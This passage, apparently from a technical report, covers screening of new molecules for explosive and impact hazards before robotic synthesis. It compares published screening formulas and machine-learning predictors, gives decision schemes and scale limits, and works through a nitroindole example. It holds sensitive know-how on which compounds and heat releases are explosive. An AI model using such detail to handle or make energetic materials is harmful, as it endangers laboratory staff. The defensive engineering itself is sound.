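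| Rule | Hits (of 70) | Misses | False alarms (of 224) | Correctly cleared | False alarms in full set (of 312) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida | 57 | 13 | 127 | 97 | 133 |
| Merck | 62 | 8 | 166 | 58 | 175 |
| Pfizer | 70 | 0 | 216 | 8 | 263 |
| Heat above 800 J/g | 69 | 1 | 204 | 20 | 245 |
| New regression, semi-conservative | 59 | 11 | 58 | 166 | Not scored |
| New regression, conservative | 69 | 1 | 136 | 88 | Not scored |

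Yoshida's formula missed 19% of the sensitive compounds and flagged 57% of the others. Pfizer's missed none, but it cleared only eight of the 294 compounds, so using it is almost the same as testing everything. A cut-off of 800 J/g, the higher of the regulators' two limits, did about as well as Pfizer's formula and does not use temperature.

A negative Yoshida score is therefore only weak reassurance. Of the 110 compounds with negative scores, 13 (12%) were sensitive, compared with 24% of the whole group. A positive score is even less informative, since only 31% of the compounds with positive scores were sensitive.

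The new regression does better because it also uses the structure. Margelefsky's team first trained a random forest, a large set of decision trees that vote on the answer, to find which variables mattered. They then put the best five into a logistic regression, which calculates the probability that a compound is sensitive:

probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Here z is a weighted sum of the molecular weight, a version of the oxygen balance, the number of azo groups, the initiation temperature and the logarithm of the heat, plus a term for each pair of these. Flagging compounds at a lower probability is more cautious, and it catches more sensitive compounds but raises more false alarms. The conservative regression caught as many sensitive compounds as the 800 J/g cut-off, with 136 false alarms instead of 204.

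Margelefsky's slide lists the accuracy of the semi-conservative regression as 85%, but the counts on the slide give (59 + 166)/294, or 77%. Accuracy is also misleading here, because a rule that never flagged anything would be right for 224 of the 294 compounds, or 76%, while missing every hazard.

The regression needs more testing before a filter relies on it. It fits 15 terms to a data set with only 70 sensitive compounds, and the slides show no test on compounds left out of the fit. The number of azo groups was one of the strongest variables, but this may partly reflect the choice of compounds, because the team had included azodicarboxylates as a family of interest. Margelefsky hoped to publish the work later in 2024, but it doesn't seem to have been published. The regression also requires a DSC result, so it can't screen molecules that nobody has made.

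### Predicting the onset temperature from structure

The easiest case is a new member of a family that chemists have already measured. Green and colleagues found that the onset temperature of phenyldiazoacetates depends on how strongly the other groups on the ring attract electrons. Chemists describe this with the Hammett constant, σ, which reference tables list for common groups. The team's equation is

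onset temperature = 28.69 σ + 107.5

The equation predicted onsets of 93 °C and 102 °C for two new compounds made to test it, and the measured onsets were 95 °C and 108 °C, respectively. These errors are smaller than the differences that a change in heating rate can cause. But the equation applies to only one family of compounds, and only to groups in two of the three kinds of position on the ring. It doesn't cover the third kind, next to the diazo-bearing carbon, where bulky groups lowered the onset by about 20 °C.

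In *Quantitative Structure-Property Relationships for Thermal Stability and Explosive Properties of Chemicals* (2013), Baati, Nanchen and colleagues at EPFL tried to predict the entire DSC curve. They treated each curve as a sum of bell-shaped peaks and predicted the position, height and width of each one. This is sensible because a tall, narrow peak shows that a compound decomposes quickly, which the onset and total heat do not reveal. They calculated 90 numerical descriptors of each molecule, such as its surface area and the charges on its atoms, and selected up to six for each equation.

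Some of the predicted curves matched the measured ones closely, but the study covered only 19 nitroaromatic compounds. The team fitted the equations to 16 and checked them on the other three. With 90 descriptors to choose from and so few compounds, some equations will look good by chance. Baati's doctoral thesis, *Predictive Models for Thermal Stability and Explosive Properties of Chemicals* (2016), extended the work to more chemical families using data from the drug company Novartis. Some of the thesis data are confidential, which makes the models harder for others to check or reuse.

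More recent models use hundreds of compounds, but their errors are still large. Davis, Ullberg and colleagues (2026), in *Differential Learning for Robust Prediction of Thermal Stability*, collected decomposition temperatures for 915 molecules. Their best model for predicting the temperature directly had an average error of 49 degrees. It was least accurate at the two ends of the range, and the compounds that decompose at the lowest temperatures are often the ones a hazard filter most needs to catch.

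The team, based at Los Alamos National Laboratory, blames much of the error on inconsistent data. Laboratories use different heating rates and sample sizes, and some report the onset of the peak while others report its top. The researchers therefore trained a neural network to compare two molecules and predict the difference between their temperatures. On 57 molecules kept out of training, it put 87% of pairs in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Accuracy was close to 100% for pairs more than about 250 degrees apart, but much lower for pairs with similar temperatures.

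A filter could use this method to compare a new molecule with a reagent that the laboratory already handles. If the model predicts that the new molecule decomposes at a much lower temperature, the laboratory has a reason to hold the experiment, but a small predicted difference provides very little information.

Glomsrud, Bynke and colleagues (2026) made the most accurate published predictions of the onset temperature itself, in *Accurate predictions of properties of energetic materials with tabular foundation models*. They used TabPFN, a neural network trained on a huge number of artificial data tables. TabPFN needs no further training for a new task. The user gives it a table of known compounds and the new one, and it predicts the new compound's value in seconds.

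TabPFN had a root-mean-square error of 49 degrees on data from 565 compounds, compared with 55 degrees for the best earlier model on the same data. Predicting the average temperature for every compound would give an error of about 89 degrees. The small improvement over the earlier model suggests that better algorithms alone will not solve the problem. Davis and colleagues recommend building a database that records how each laboratory made its measurements.

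An error of 49 degrees can matter a great deal. Green and colleagues describe a formula that the drug company GSK uses to set an initial temperature limit for a process:

maximum temperature = 0.7 × initiation temperature − 46

At this temperature limit, a runaway should take at least 24 hours to develop. In a slow DSC run, ethyl phenyldiazoacetate had an initiation temperature of 80 °C, which gives a limit of 10 °C. If a model predicted 129 °C instead, the limit would be 44 °C, and a robot could warm the pure compound well above a safe temperature.

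### Predicting impact sensitivity from structure

Other models predict sensitivity directly rather than through the DSC result. Most of their developers want to help chemists design energetic materials. A filter needs only a yes-or-no answer from these models, so the number of sensitive compounds they miss matters more than their overall accuracy.

*Understanding impact sensitivity of energetic molecules by supervised machine learning* (Quayle, Mohan and colleagues, 2025) collects impact results for 485 energetic solids and divides them at 8 joules. This is roughly the boundary between primary explosives, which go off very easily, and secondary explosives, which need a stronger stimulus. Using classes instead of exact values let the team include compounds that had not reacted at 40 joules, the usual upper limit of the test, and so have no exact value.

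The study's best model, a random forest, classified 79% of the test molecules correctly. But it missed 14 of the 47 sensitive ones, or 30%, and wrongly flagged 12 of the other 75. Its accuracy on its training molecules was 95%, which suggests some overfitting. Dividing the compounds into five classes reduced accuracy to 48%.

The model flags a compound when it assigns the sensitive class a probability above 50%. A laboratory could miss fewer sensitive compounds by flagging at a lower probability, as Merck's conservative regression appears to do. This would not move the 8-joule boundary between the classes. A compound that reacts at 10 joules would still belong to the less sensitive class, even though a chemist would not want a robot to scrape it out of a vial.

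Because so few measurements are available, Hutchings, Davis and Marrs at Los Alamos supplemented them with estimates. *Predicting drop-weight impact sensitivity directly from molecular structure using physics-informed machine learning* describes a neural network that predicts sensitivity from a SMILES string. It was trained on test results for about 500 molecules and estimates from a physics-based model for more than 10,000 others. The researchers report that the network is at least as accurate as the best published models. The extra molecules give the network a wider range of structures to learn from, but it may also learn any systematic errors in the estimates.

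Glomsrud and colleagues also used TabPFN to predict impact sensitivity, measured as the energy at which half of the blows set off the sample. They used 1,533 measurements of 516 energetic compounds. The typical error was 0.28 on a base-10 logarithmic scale, or a factor of about 1.9. If the model predicts 10 joules, the true value could easily be 5 or 19. Predicting the average for every compound would be off by a factor of about 3.2.

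TabPFN's inputs for this task include the laboratory, the test procedure and whether the sample lay on grit paper, since these can affect the test result. A new molecule hasn't been tested, so a filter that uses the model has to assume values for these inputs. It should use the same values for every molecule so that the predictions are comparable.

TabPFN also estimates how likely each possible value is, so a filter could flag a compound with, for example, a 5% chance of reacting below a chosen energy, even if its most likely value is well above that energy. Glomsrud and colleagues compared these estimates with repeated measurements for five explosives. The estimates agreed well with the measurements for three and overstated the sensitivity of the other two. This is encouraging, but five compounds are too few to show that a predicted 5% chance is accurate.

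### From explosives to drug intermediates

All these sensitivity models were trained on explosives and related compounds, but a filter in a drug laboratory would mostly screen reagents and intermediates. Five standard explosives account for more than half of the impact measurements that Glomsrud and colleagues used, and one of them accounts for almost a third. The team adjusted its error score so that these five would not dominate it. But like Davis and colleagues and Quayle and colleagues, the team took its test compounds from the same collection as its training compounds. None of the three teams tested its model on a separate set of drug intermediates.

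Yoshida's formula came from a small set of mostly sensitive substances, and when Merck tried it on pharmaceutical compounds, it wrongly flagged more than half of the insensitive ones. A machine-learned model trained on hundreds of compounds may transfer better, but it would need a similar test to confirm that.

Some molecules are clearly outside the models' range. Davis and colleagues used only compounds of carbon, hydrogen, nitrogen and oxygen, so their training data contain no sulfonyl azides or nitrogen–chlorine compounds. Quayle and colleagues left out salts, hydrates and liquids, which excludes the hydrated HOBt that suppliers ship and the liquid ethyl phenyldiazoacetate. Their model also associates azides with high sensitivity, but 28 of the 30 azides in their data were very sensitive, so the data include few of the milder ones that appear in medicines.

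For an unfamiliar molecule, many models predict a value close to the average of their training data. For impact sensitivity, TabPFN's average prediction was about 13 joules when the team left out the most common explosive. An ordinary drug intermediate with a prediction near that value would wrongly look fairly sensitive. For decomposition temperature, the median in the data of Davis and colleagues is about 221 °C, so a model that predicts a value near it could instead miss a compound that decomposes at 80 °C.

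A filter should therefore check whether a molecule resembles the training data before it runs a model. If the molecule contains an element or energetic group that is missing from the data, or is in a form that the developers excluded, the filter should record that it has no prediction. The classifier has a miss rate of 30% even on familiar molecules, so it is better suited to adding alerts than to removing them, and a prediction of low sensitivity should not cancel an alert for an energetic group.

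### Putting predicted values into the Yoshida formula

A programmer might try to solve the problem by combining methods: calculate the heat, predict the onset and put both into Yoshida's formula. The errors then combine as well. For small errors, the impact score changes by about

0.43 × (error in heat / heat) − 0.31 × (error in onset / (onset − 25))

An error in the onset temperature matters most for compounds that decompose at low temperatures, because it is proportionally larger. Ethyl phenyldiazoacetate illustrates the effect of a 49-degree error in onset, in either direction, and of a calculated heat twice the real one. CHETAH's maximum heat for di-tert-butyl peroxide was slightly more than twice the real value.

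| Onset used (°C) | Score with measured heat, 539 J/g | Score with doubled heat, 1,078 J/g |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | +0.02 | +0.32 |
| 109 (measured) | −0.26 | +0.05 |
| 158 | −0.40 | −0.10 |

The verdict changes in three of the five cases with an error. The errors can also cancel, as in the bottom right-hand cell, where the score is negative only because the predicted onset and heat are both far too high. A programmer who checked only the final verdict would think both predictions were accurate.

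A predicted temperature may not match the definition used in a screening formula. Yoshida's formula uses the onset temperature and Pfizer's uses the initiation temperature, but the training data mix several definitions and heating rates. For ethyl phenyldiazoacetate, the two temperatures are 22 degrees apart in the same DSC run.

Predicted values can still be good enough if the compound is far from the limit. A 450 g/mol drug candidate with one aromatic nitro group releases roughly 670 J/g. With that heat release, Yoshida's formula flags it as impact-sensitive only if the onset is below about 75 °C. Maule and colleagues cite a 1991 survey of 115 nitro compounds, mostly aromatic, with an average onset of 300 °C. An error of 49 degrees, or even 100, would rarely change the classification.

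Pfizer's formula flags the same candidate if the initiation temperature is below about 210 °C. That is only 90 degrees below the survey's average onset, and initiation comes earlier than onset, so the prediction error could easily change the result. A filter can detect such cases by calculating the score with the highest and lowest plausible values of both the heat and the temperature. If all the scores have the same sign, the prediction errors do not affect the result, although the formula may still be wrong. If the signs differ, the filter should treat the sensitivity as unknown.

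## Turning the checks into a decision

The checks will often return "unknown" for a molecule that nobody has made, but the filter must still return a decision on the experiment. Regulators and drug companies have dealt with similar problems for decades, and three of their schemes for combining the evidence are public: the United Nations screening procedure, a flow chart from AstraZeneca, and the hazard score OREOS. All three assume that someone has a sample or can make one, so a filter can't use them unchanged.

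### The United Nations screen

The United Nations procedure decides whether a new substance has to go through the official tests for explosives. United Nations (2019) lets a company skip those tests for an organic substance if any one of these statements is true:

- The molecule has no chemical group associated with explosive properties.
- It has such groups, they include oxygen, and the oxygen balance is below −200.
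- Its heat of decomposition is below 500 J/g.
- Its decomposition starts at 500 °C or above.

A separate note sets a limit of 800 J/g. Below that, a company can skip the tests of whether a detonation would travel through the substance, but not the tests that heat it or ignite it in a closed space.

The last two exemptions require calorimetry, so a filter with no sample can apply only the first two. Of these, the oxygen balance exemption is unreliable, as tert-butyl peroxybenzoate shows. For an untested molecule, that leaves the search for listed groups, and finding one means only that the molecule is not exempt.

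Programmers also need to be careful about which version of the exemption they copy, because the wording differs. The European text, in REACH Online's *Additional Classification Considerations*, exempts a substance if its heat is below 500 J/g and its onset is below 500 °C. Read literally, this does not exempt a compound that releases 400 J/g at 520 °C, which the United Nations text exempts on both heat and onset. The American rule, in OSHA's *B.1.1 Definitions and general considerations*, also joins the two conditions with "and". The United Nations published an amendment to the manual's eighth edition in October 2025, so a laboratory should record which edition its filter follows.

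A flow chart by Westwood, Londesbrough and colleagues (2016), in *Explosivity*, contains a more dangerous error. It sends a compound for testing only if the oxygen balance is below −200, which reverses the real rule. A filter built on this chart would exempt TNT from testing, because TNT has a balance of −74.

The same team found that testing a compound that is "not exempt" can be slow and expensive. They were developing a cancer drug with two N-oxide groups and had mistaken a feature in its thermal data for a sharp melting point. A review found that the compound decomposed at 190 °C and released up to 1,000 J/g. The team needed several weeks to find a laboratory that could test explosives and also handle an anti-cancer compound. The formal tests used 200 to 250 grams, cost more than £72,000, and showed that the drug was not explosive. This result came more than a year after the team first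 saw the heat release. Westwood and colleagues recommend looking for such groups at the design stage and then running DSC on a few milligrams.

### AstraZeneca's flow chart and its tests

AstraZeneca designed its flow chart to send fewer compounds to the formal tests. Tickner and colleagues say that industry generally considers the United Nations criteria far too cautious for ordinary chemical processing. Their chart therefore raises the heat limit for compounds with a listed group from 500 to 800 J/g. Merck's collection gives this some support, since a limit of 800 J/g missed only one of its 70 impact-sensitive compounds. But explosions can be set off in ways other than impact, and the official text relaxes only the detonation tests at 800 J/g.

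Compounds above the limit go on to laboratory tests, most of which need more material than the one before:

| Test | Sample | What the technician does | Positive result |
|---|---|---|---|
| DSC | 1–3 mg | Warms it by 5 °C a minute in a sealed, gold-plated crucible | 800 J/g or more |
| Falling weight | 100 mg of solid per drop, eight drops | Strikes it with up to 49 joules | A crack, spark or flame in any drop |
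| Carius tube | 3 g | Warms it by 2 °C a minute in a closed, thick-walled glass tube | Pressure rises from 200 to 400 psi in 100 milliseconds or less |
| Time/pressure | 5 g, three times | Ignites it in a closed steel vessel | Pressure rises from 100 to 300 psi in under 30 milliseconds |
| Koenen | 27 cubic centimetres per tube | Heats it with four gas burners in a steel tube that has a hole in its lid | The tube bursts into three or more pieces with a hole of 2 mm or wider |

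In the falling-weight test, 49 joules corresponds to a 10-kilogram weight falling 49 centimetres. AstraZeneca considers this harder than any blow in normal plant work. A compound that only smokes or decomposes quietly still counts as negative. A compound that explodes at 2 joules or less is too dangerous to transport in the form tested.

The Carius tube reduces formal testing the most, because AstraZeneca uses it to predict the Koenen and time/pressure results from only 3 grams. Technicians repeat the Koenen test with different-sized holes in the lid to find the widest hole at which the tube still bursts. Gas escapes easily through a wide hole, so a compound that still bursts the tube must produce gas very quickly. The Carius tube measures the speed of gas production more directly, by timing the pressure rise.

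The Carius tube test usually errs on the side of caution. For example, the foaming agent azodicarbonamide fails it but passes the Koenen test. However, Tickner and colleagues also report two compounds that passed the Carius tube test but failed the Koenen test. One, a nitropyrazole acid, first gives off gas with little heat and decomposes violently only later. Its pressure took more than two minutes to rise. For the other, 2,4-dinitrophenylhydrazine with 30% water, the pressure rise took 53 seconds.

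The Carius tube is worse at predicting detonation, catching only about 70% of the compounds that failed detonation tests. One of those tests, the gap test, needs about a kilogram of material. AstraZeneca argues that it can usually postpone the gap test until it needs to transport a compound, because its plants contain nothing that could deliver a detonation shock. That argument is weaker for a robot that stores several energetic compounds side by side in one rack.

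### Adding up the points in OREOS

OREOS replaces the sequence of tests with a sum. According to Stuart (2023), in *PubChem and OREOS explosive potential*, chemists at the drug company Vertex in Boston developed it. The CSB used it after the Optima Belle explosion and gives these points:

| Input | 1 point | 2 points | 4 points | 8 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen balance | – | Below −240 or above 160 | −240 to −120, or 80 to 160 | −120 to 80 |
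| Rule of six | – | Pass | – | Fail |
| Explosive group | No | – | – | Yes |
| Onset temperature | Above 300 °C | 200 to 300 °C | 125 to 200 °C | Below 125 °C |
| Scale | Under 5 g | 5 to 100 g | 100 to 500 g | Over 500 g |

A total of 7 to 17 is a low hazard, 18 to 27 medium, and 28 to 40 high. The developers recommend accelerating rate calorimetry or a small explosivity test for a low hazard, and require one of the two for a medium hazard. For a high hazard, they also require formal explosives tests and advise the chemist to consider other methods.

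The disinfectant at Optima Belle scored 8 points on each of four inputs, for a total of 32. The CSB left out the fifth input, oxygen balance, because the compound does not decompose as the formula assumes. The total of 32 is enough for a high rating whatever the fifth score would have been.

The score would also have been high with the data sheet's decomposition temperature of 240 °C, the mistaken figure that misled the companies. The onset would then add only 2 points instead of 8, bringing the four inputs to 26. Oxygen balance adds at least 2 more, for a total of at least 28. By contrast, the CSB's Yoshida score for explosion propagation was barely positive, at 0.0000045. A measured heat just 1% lower would have made it negative.

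OREOS has serious weaknesses for a robot that makes milligrams. It does not use the heat of decomposition, so a compound that releases 300 J/g can score the same as one that releases 3,000 J/g. It also treats all amounts below 5 grams alike, although 4 grams of an explosive could badly injure someone and 4 milligrams probably would not. Below 5 grams, a compound that passes the rule of six can never rate high, because its maximum score is 8 + 2 + 8 + 8 + 1, or 27. OREOS is therefore more useful for deciding whether to scale up than for approving the first few milligrams.

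### When there is no onset temperature

Stuart's post relays a note from a PubChem staff member who believed the database could compute three of the five inputs and leave the user to supply the other two. The three are presumably oxygen balance, the rule of six and the explosive group, which depend only on structure. The other two would be the scale, which is in the synthesis plan, and the onset temperature, which nobody can measure without a sample.

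If a program skips a missing onset temperature, the compound in effect gets zero points for it, fewer than even the most stable compound would earn. Using a predicted onset is better, but the best models are typically off by 49 degrees. The middle two temperature bands are only 75 and 100 degrees wide, so a prediction can easily fall in the wrong band.

The filter can instead check whether the missing input matters, as the CSB's example suggests. It calculates the total twice, adding 1 point to the sum of the other four inputs the first time and 8 points the second. If both totals fall in the same band, the filter can use that band without knowing the onset. This happens when the other four inputs add up to 9 or less, 17 to 19, or 27 or more. Otherwise the filter should use the higher band until someone has run DSC.

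A prediction can still narrow the range if the filter allows a wide margin. Subtracting two typical errors, about 100 degrees, from a predicted onset of 320 °C leaves about 220 °C, which supports 2 points but not 1. The filter should use predictions this way only for molecules that resemble the model's training data.

### Four verdicts

A filter for a robot needs one more verdict than approve, escalate and refuse. It should also be able to approve an experiment under a limit on the amount, concentration or temperature:

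| Verdict | When the filter returns it |
|---|---|
| Approve | No molecule on the list raises an alert, or test results cover the planned amount, form and temperature |
| Approve under a limit | A molecule might be explosive, but the limit keeps the consequences tolerable even if it is |
| Escalate | The decision depends on a fact that a person or a test could supply |
| Refuse | The plan includes a step that the laboratory has ruled out, and more information would not change that |

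The limit lets the filter use the worst case for each molecule and check only whether the laboratory could tolerate the result. Otherwise, the filter would have to escalate nearly every new molecule with an energetic group.

How much is tolerable depends on what an explosion would do. Tickner and colleagues give this scale, from a handbook of hazardous chemicals:

| Amount of explosive | Likely result |
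|---|---|
| 1 g | Serious injury to someone holding it |
| 10 g | Very serious injury to someone close to it |
| 100 g | Almost certain death for anyone holding it or right beside it |

Ten milligrams is a hundredth of the smallest amount on this scale, and no one is holding the robot's vial. An explosion could still break glass and injure an eye, so the robot needs a shield. But in most laboratories that risk is acceptable for a compound that is probably harmless. A ban would prevent the small risk, but no one would learn whether the compound is dangerous, and the laboratory would face the same question with the next similar molecule.

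AstraZeneca's limits depend on how likely a compound is to react to a blow or friction. Lower-risk compounds have a single energetic group and, for nitro compounds, at least eight carbons. Most others are higher-risk.

| Risk | Amount | Main precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Lower | Under 1 g | No heating without solvent, no grinding or striking |
| Lower | 1–10 g | The same, and storage in plastic containers |
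| Lower | Over 10 g | Call the safety group; keep in at least twice its weight of solvent |
| Higher | Under 100 mg | No heating without solvent, no grinding or striking, storage in plastic containers |
| Higher | Over 100 mg | Keep in at least five times its weight of solvent, unless tests and the safety group allow otherwise |

Vertex also uses quantity, but to decide when a chemist must send a sample for DSC. *Process Safety at Vertex Pharmaceuticals* (Sperry, 2019) describes a workflow that requires DSC above 25 grams for a compound with no energetic group, above 5 grams for a compound with one, and at any scale for a compound with two or more. These thresholds suit chemists who know what they are handling and can adjust. A robot following them could make 4 grams of a one-group compound and scrape it out of a flask before anyone had tested it, so AstraZeneca's lower limits are a better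 model for a filter.

A limit also has to apply to the combined amount in one place, because an explosion in one vial could set off its neighbours. A rack of 96 vials with 10 milligrams each holds nearly a gram. The filter should add up the dry energetic material in each rack, oven and storage cabinet, and check the total before every run. This would also provide the kind of record that Texas Tech lacked when its 100-milligram limit existed only by word of mouth.

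Some compounds are too dangerous to handle as dry solids in any practical amount. For example, the filter should refuse any step that isolates an organic azide with more nitrogens than carbons.

### Changing the plan instead of stopping it

A refusal or an escalation is more useful if it comes with an alternative the planner can try. AstraZeneca tells its chemists to consider other routes if a potentially explosive compound is only an intermediate. In one example from the University of Illinois, chemists can replace an organic azide with a mesylate, which has no explosive properties, and still reach the same product. The university also recommends trimethylsilyldiazomethane as a safer substitute for diazomethane, which can explode on contact with scratched glass. The filter has to check the new route from the beginning, because a change of reagents also changes the by-products.

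If the intermediate is unavoidable, the robot can often keep it in solution and run the next step in the same flask. The filter can calculate how much solvent this takes. For a compound that releases Q joules per gram, the fraction x of the mixture's mass that keeps the temperature rise below ΔT is

x = c ΔT / Q

where c is the heat capacity, about 2 joules per gram per degree. For a compound that releases 1,700 J/g, a rise of at most 50 degrees allows a concentration of about 6%, or 16 times its weight of solvent. AstraZeneca's minimum of twice the weight would allow a rise of about 280 degrees, and five times the weight about 140. Those amounts may be enough to protect against a blow, but they would not stop a runaway from boiling the solvent away. The company also warns chemists not to lose solvent by accident, for example when a condenser fails. A robot should stop heating if its condenser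 does.

When someone needs the dry solid, the robot should first make a few milligrams for DSC, which resolves most of the uncertainty left after checking the structure. A compound that releases less than 500 J/g when it decomposes is exempt from the explosives tests, and AstraZeneca would raise this limit to 800 J/g for compounds other than azides. If the compound releases more, a person should decide whether the project is worth the larger tests. Vertex has its process-safety group review any compound that begins to decompose below 150 °C and releases more than 150 J/g.

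A compound exempt from the explosives tests can still be dangerous to heat. If its decomposition releases 500 J/g, it could warm itself by about 250 °C. According to an industry presentation quoted by the CSB, a decomposition of that size starting from 150 °C leads to a severe thermal explosion in less than an hour. The United Nations uses a lower limit, 300 J/g, to screen for self-reactive substances.

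The DSC result also helps set a maximum temperature, but a fixed margin is risky. A common rule of thumb is to stay 100 degrees below the onset. For Compound A, the drug intermediate with a DSC onset of 244 °C, this rule would allow 144 °C, yet the damp powder could run away in the plant's dryer at about 80 °C. At Optima Belle, the data sheet's 240 °C would have allowed 140 °C, and the company planned to heat the powder to 120 °C. The CSB later estimated that a runaway would take 24 hours at 49 °C. It advises companies to use assessment tools and detailed tests instead of the 100-degree rule. A filter can use the margin for milligrams in an open vial, but should escalate any plan to heat a larger batch.

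Chemists should increase the amount in steps. The University of Illinois tells them to begin below 1 gram and never to scale up by more than five times in one experiment. The Chan–Lam project went from a well to a flask holding more than 500 times as much material. For a potentially explosive product, the Illinois rule would require at least three intermediate batches, giving chemists a chance to notice unexpected heat or gas in each one.

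### Combining findings without losing a warning

The program that combines a molecule's several checks can introduce errors of its own. Zhang and colleagues showed this when they tested ChemTriage, their reviewer for synthesis plans. They took 34 published procedures and wrote three versions of the laboratory's records for each, making 102 cases. ChemTriage should approve the plan in the version where the records support it, escalate it where a decisive fact is missing, and reject it where a record conflicts with it.

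The team scored each system by balanced accuracy, the average of its success rates on the three kinds of case. On the 96 cases that both systems completed, ChemTriage scored 70.8% and a single model, GPT-5.6 Sol, scored 59.4%. Most of the gain came from approving more of the sound plans. ChemTriage approved 12 of the 32 and held the other 20, while the single model approved five. But ChemTriage also wrongly approved six of the 64 other plans, compared with four for the single model.

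The committee of specialist models did worse than either, partly because its final rule discarded valid objections. In one case, the model that weighed the specialists' reports rejected a plan, but the rule approved it, even though the laboratory had allotted less reagent, a lower temperature and a shorter time than the published procedure required. When Zhang and colleagues reran the rule on the same reports with each of the three verdicts the model could have given, it approved the plan every time.

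In a version that kept the model's objections, wrong approvals on a small set of development cases fell from three of six to one of six, but unnecessary holds rose from one of four to three of four. The rule for combining findings therefore affects both kinds of error, even with the same reviewers.

ChemTriage avoids the problem by ranking its findings. It labels each requirement established, unresolved or contradicted, and no later stage can overrule a review's finding that the plan fails an explicit criterion. The program rejects the plan if any relevant requirement is contradicted, escalates it if any is unresolved, and approves it otherwise.

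ChemTriage's cases test whether a laboratory has the right reagents, vessels, atmosphere and cooling for a published synthesis of a known product. They don't measure how well ChemTriage recognises explosion hazards, so its accuracy on them can't be used to estimate how many dangerous new molecules it would miss.

The ranking is still a good model for a hazard filter. The filter can order its verdicts from approve to refuse and return the most restrictive one that any molecule receives at any step. A measurement can cancel an alert if the sample had the same form and purity as the planned material, but a reassuring estimate, such as a low calculated heat, never should. If a check crashes, the filter should hold the experiment.

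A second language model is a weaker safeguard than it seems because it can repeat the first one's mistakes. Of the 19 cases that both ChemTriage and GPT-5.6 Sol got wrong, they gave the same wrong answer in 18, which is unsurprising because ChemTriage uses Sol as its second reviewer. A calculation or measurement is more likely than a related model to catch a language model's mistake.

### A nitroindole from proposal to verdict

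2-Methyl-4-nitroindole, one of the compounds AstraZeneca tested, is a realistic example because its structure looks unremarkable. Suppose nobody has made it yet and an AI planner proposes it as an intermediate. The robot would make 5 millimoles, filter off the solid, dry it in an oven at 60 °C, and leave it in a sealed vial overnight. The filter checks every molecule on the list, but the verdict depends on this one.

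| Check | Output | How the filter treats missing data |
|---|---|---|
| List of molecules | Up to 0.88 g, dry, at 60 °C, later sealed | Assumes a 100% yield |
| Database lookup | No entry | Draws no conclusion and judges the structure |
| Energetic groups | One nitro group on an aromatic ring | Nothing missing |
| Oxygen balance | −182, so no exemption | Nothing missing |
| Rule of six | Pass, with nine carbons for one group | Nothing missing |
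| Heat of decomposition | About 1,700 J/g expected, 3,800 J/g at most | Uses the maximum to set limits |
| Onset temperature | No measurement | Tries the full range |
| Impact sensitivity | Unknown | Keeps the alert |
| OREOS | 16 to 23, low or medium | Uses medium |

The expected heat is the typical 300 kilojoules per mole for an aromatic nitro group, divided by the molar mass of 176. The filter calculates the maximum from the heat of formation, roughly 110 kilojoules per mole, and the assumption that the molecule breaks down into water, methane, carbon and nitrogen.

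Impact sensitivity is unknown because Yoshida's formula gives different results across the plausible range of decomposition energies. At 1,700 J/g, it flags the compound only if the onset temperature is below about 210 °C, which would be low for an aromatic nitro compound. At 3,800 J/g, it flags the compound at any onset temperature up to about 580 °C.

Under OREOS, the molecule scores 4 points for oxygen balance, 2 for the rule of six, 8 for the nitro group and 1 for scale. That totals 15, and the onset temperature adds between 1 and 8 more. A medium rating requires a calorimetry or explosivity test, but AstraZeneca's Carius tube test would need more than three times the material in the whole planned batch.

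The compound fits AstraZeneca's lower-risk category, and 0.88 grams is below the 1-gram threshold. Even then, the company advises against heating a compound without solvent, as the plan's oven step would, and against enclosing it, because gas could burst the container. The filter should therefore block the oven step and the sealed vial, and give the planner two alternatives.

One option is to skip the isolation and carry the compound into the next step in solution. At the maximum heat of 3,800 J/g, keeping the temperature rise below 50 degrees takes about 33 grams of solvent, which fits easily in an ordinary flask. The filter can approve this plan without a measurement because it used the maximum heat. The plan does require a solvent that will not react with the compound, and a program that never evaporates the solvent or chills the flask enough for crystals to form. With those conditions,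 the verdict is to approve under a limit.

The other alternative is for a project that needs the dry solid. The filter approves a first batch of 25 milligrams, which the robot dries at room temperature in an open vial behind a shield. The filter then sends 3 milligrams for DSC and escalates any larger batch until the result arrives. If the measured heat is above 800 J/g, as the estimate suggests, a safety specialist decides whether to go on to the falling-weight and Carius tube tests. If each batch is five times the last, the robot would reach the 3 grams needed for the Carius tube test in three more batches, of 125 milligrams, 625 milligrams and 3.1 grams.

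AstraZeneca's Carius tube and Koenen tests on the dry compound were positive, so this caution is reasonable. The original plan might well have caused no incident, since 60 °C is probably far below the onset temperature, but a faulty oven controller could have overheated the compound. Refusing to make the compound would also have been a mistake, given its lower-risk rating for small-scale work.

The filter also has to record how dry each test sample was, because 4% water was enough to reverse this compound's Carius tube result. If the robot submitted a damp sample and the filter recorded the result by structure alone, a later plan to heat the dry powder would look safe.

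## Weighing missed hazards against blocked discoveries

A chemist could review the nitroindole plan in an afternoon and reach a sensible verdict. An automated laboratory may propose thousands of molecules a year, and at that volume even a small error rate can produce many mistakes. With a given set of checks, adjusting the filter to miss fewer hazards will normally make it block more harmless experiments. Somebody therefore has to decide how much research the laboratory will give up to prevent one more explosion.

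### Ten thousand proposed molecules

Suppose an AI planner proposes 10,000 molecules, of which 100 (1%) are sensitive to impact and 9,900 are not. The 1% is an assumption, since nobody seems to have tested an unselected set of new molecules. The error rates used for this table come from the 382 compounds that Margelefsky collected to re-examine Yoshida's formula.

| Rule | Sensitive molecules missed (of 100) | Safe molecules flagged (of 9,900) | Flags per real hazard |
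|---|---|---|---|
| Yoshida | 19 | 4,200 | 53 |
| Merck | 11 | 5,600 | 64 |
| Heat above 800 J/g | 1 | 7,800 | 80 |
| Pfizer | 0 | 8,300 | 84 |

Yoshida's formula caught 81% of the sensitive compounds in the collection and flagged 43% of the rest. Pfizer's version caught all the sensitive compounds, but in this example it would let only about 1,600 of the 9,900 safe molecules go ahead. All four rules need a DSC result, so for molecules nobody has made, a filter would have to use predicted values and would probably do worse.

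In Margelefsky's collection, 30% of the compounds that Yoshida's formula flagged were sensitive. Here the figure is below 2%, because sensitive molecules make up 1% of the proposals and 18% of the collection. Elkan (2001), in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, derives a correction for such differences. In terms of odds, it is

new odds = old odds × [b′ / (1 − b′)] / [b / (1 − b)]

where b is the share of hazardous compounds in the original data and b′ is their share among the laboratory's own proposals. The correction matters for machine-learned models too. If a model fitted to Margelefsky's collection gives a molecule a 50% chance of being sensitive, the chance in this laboratory is only about 4%.

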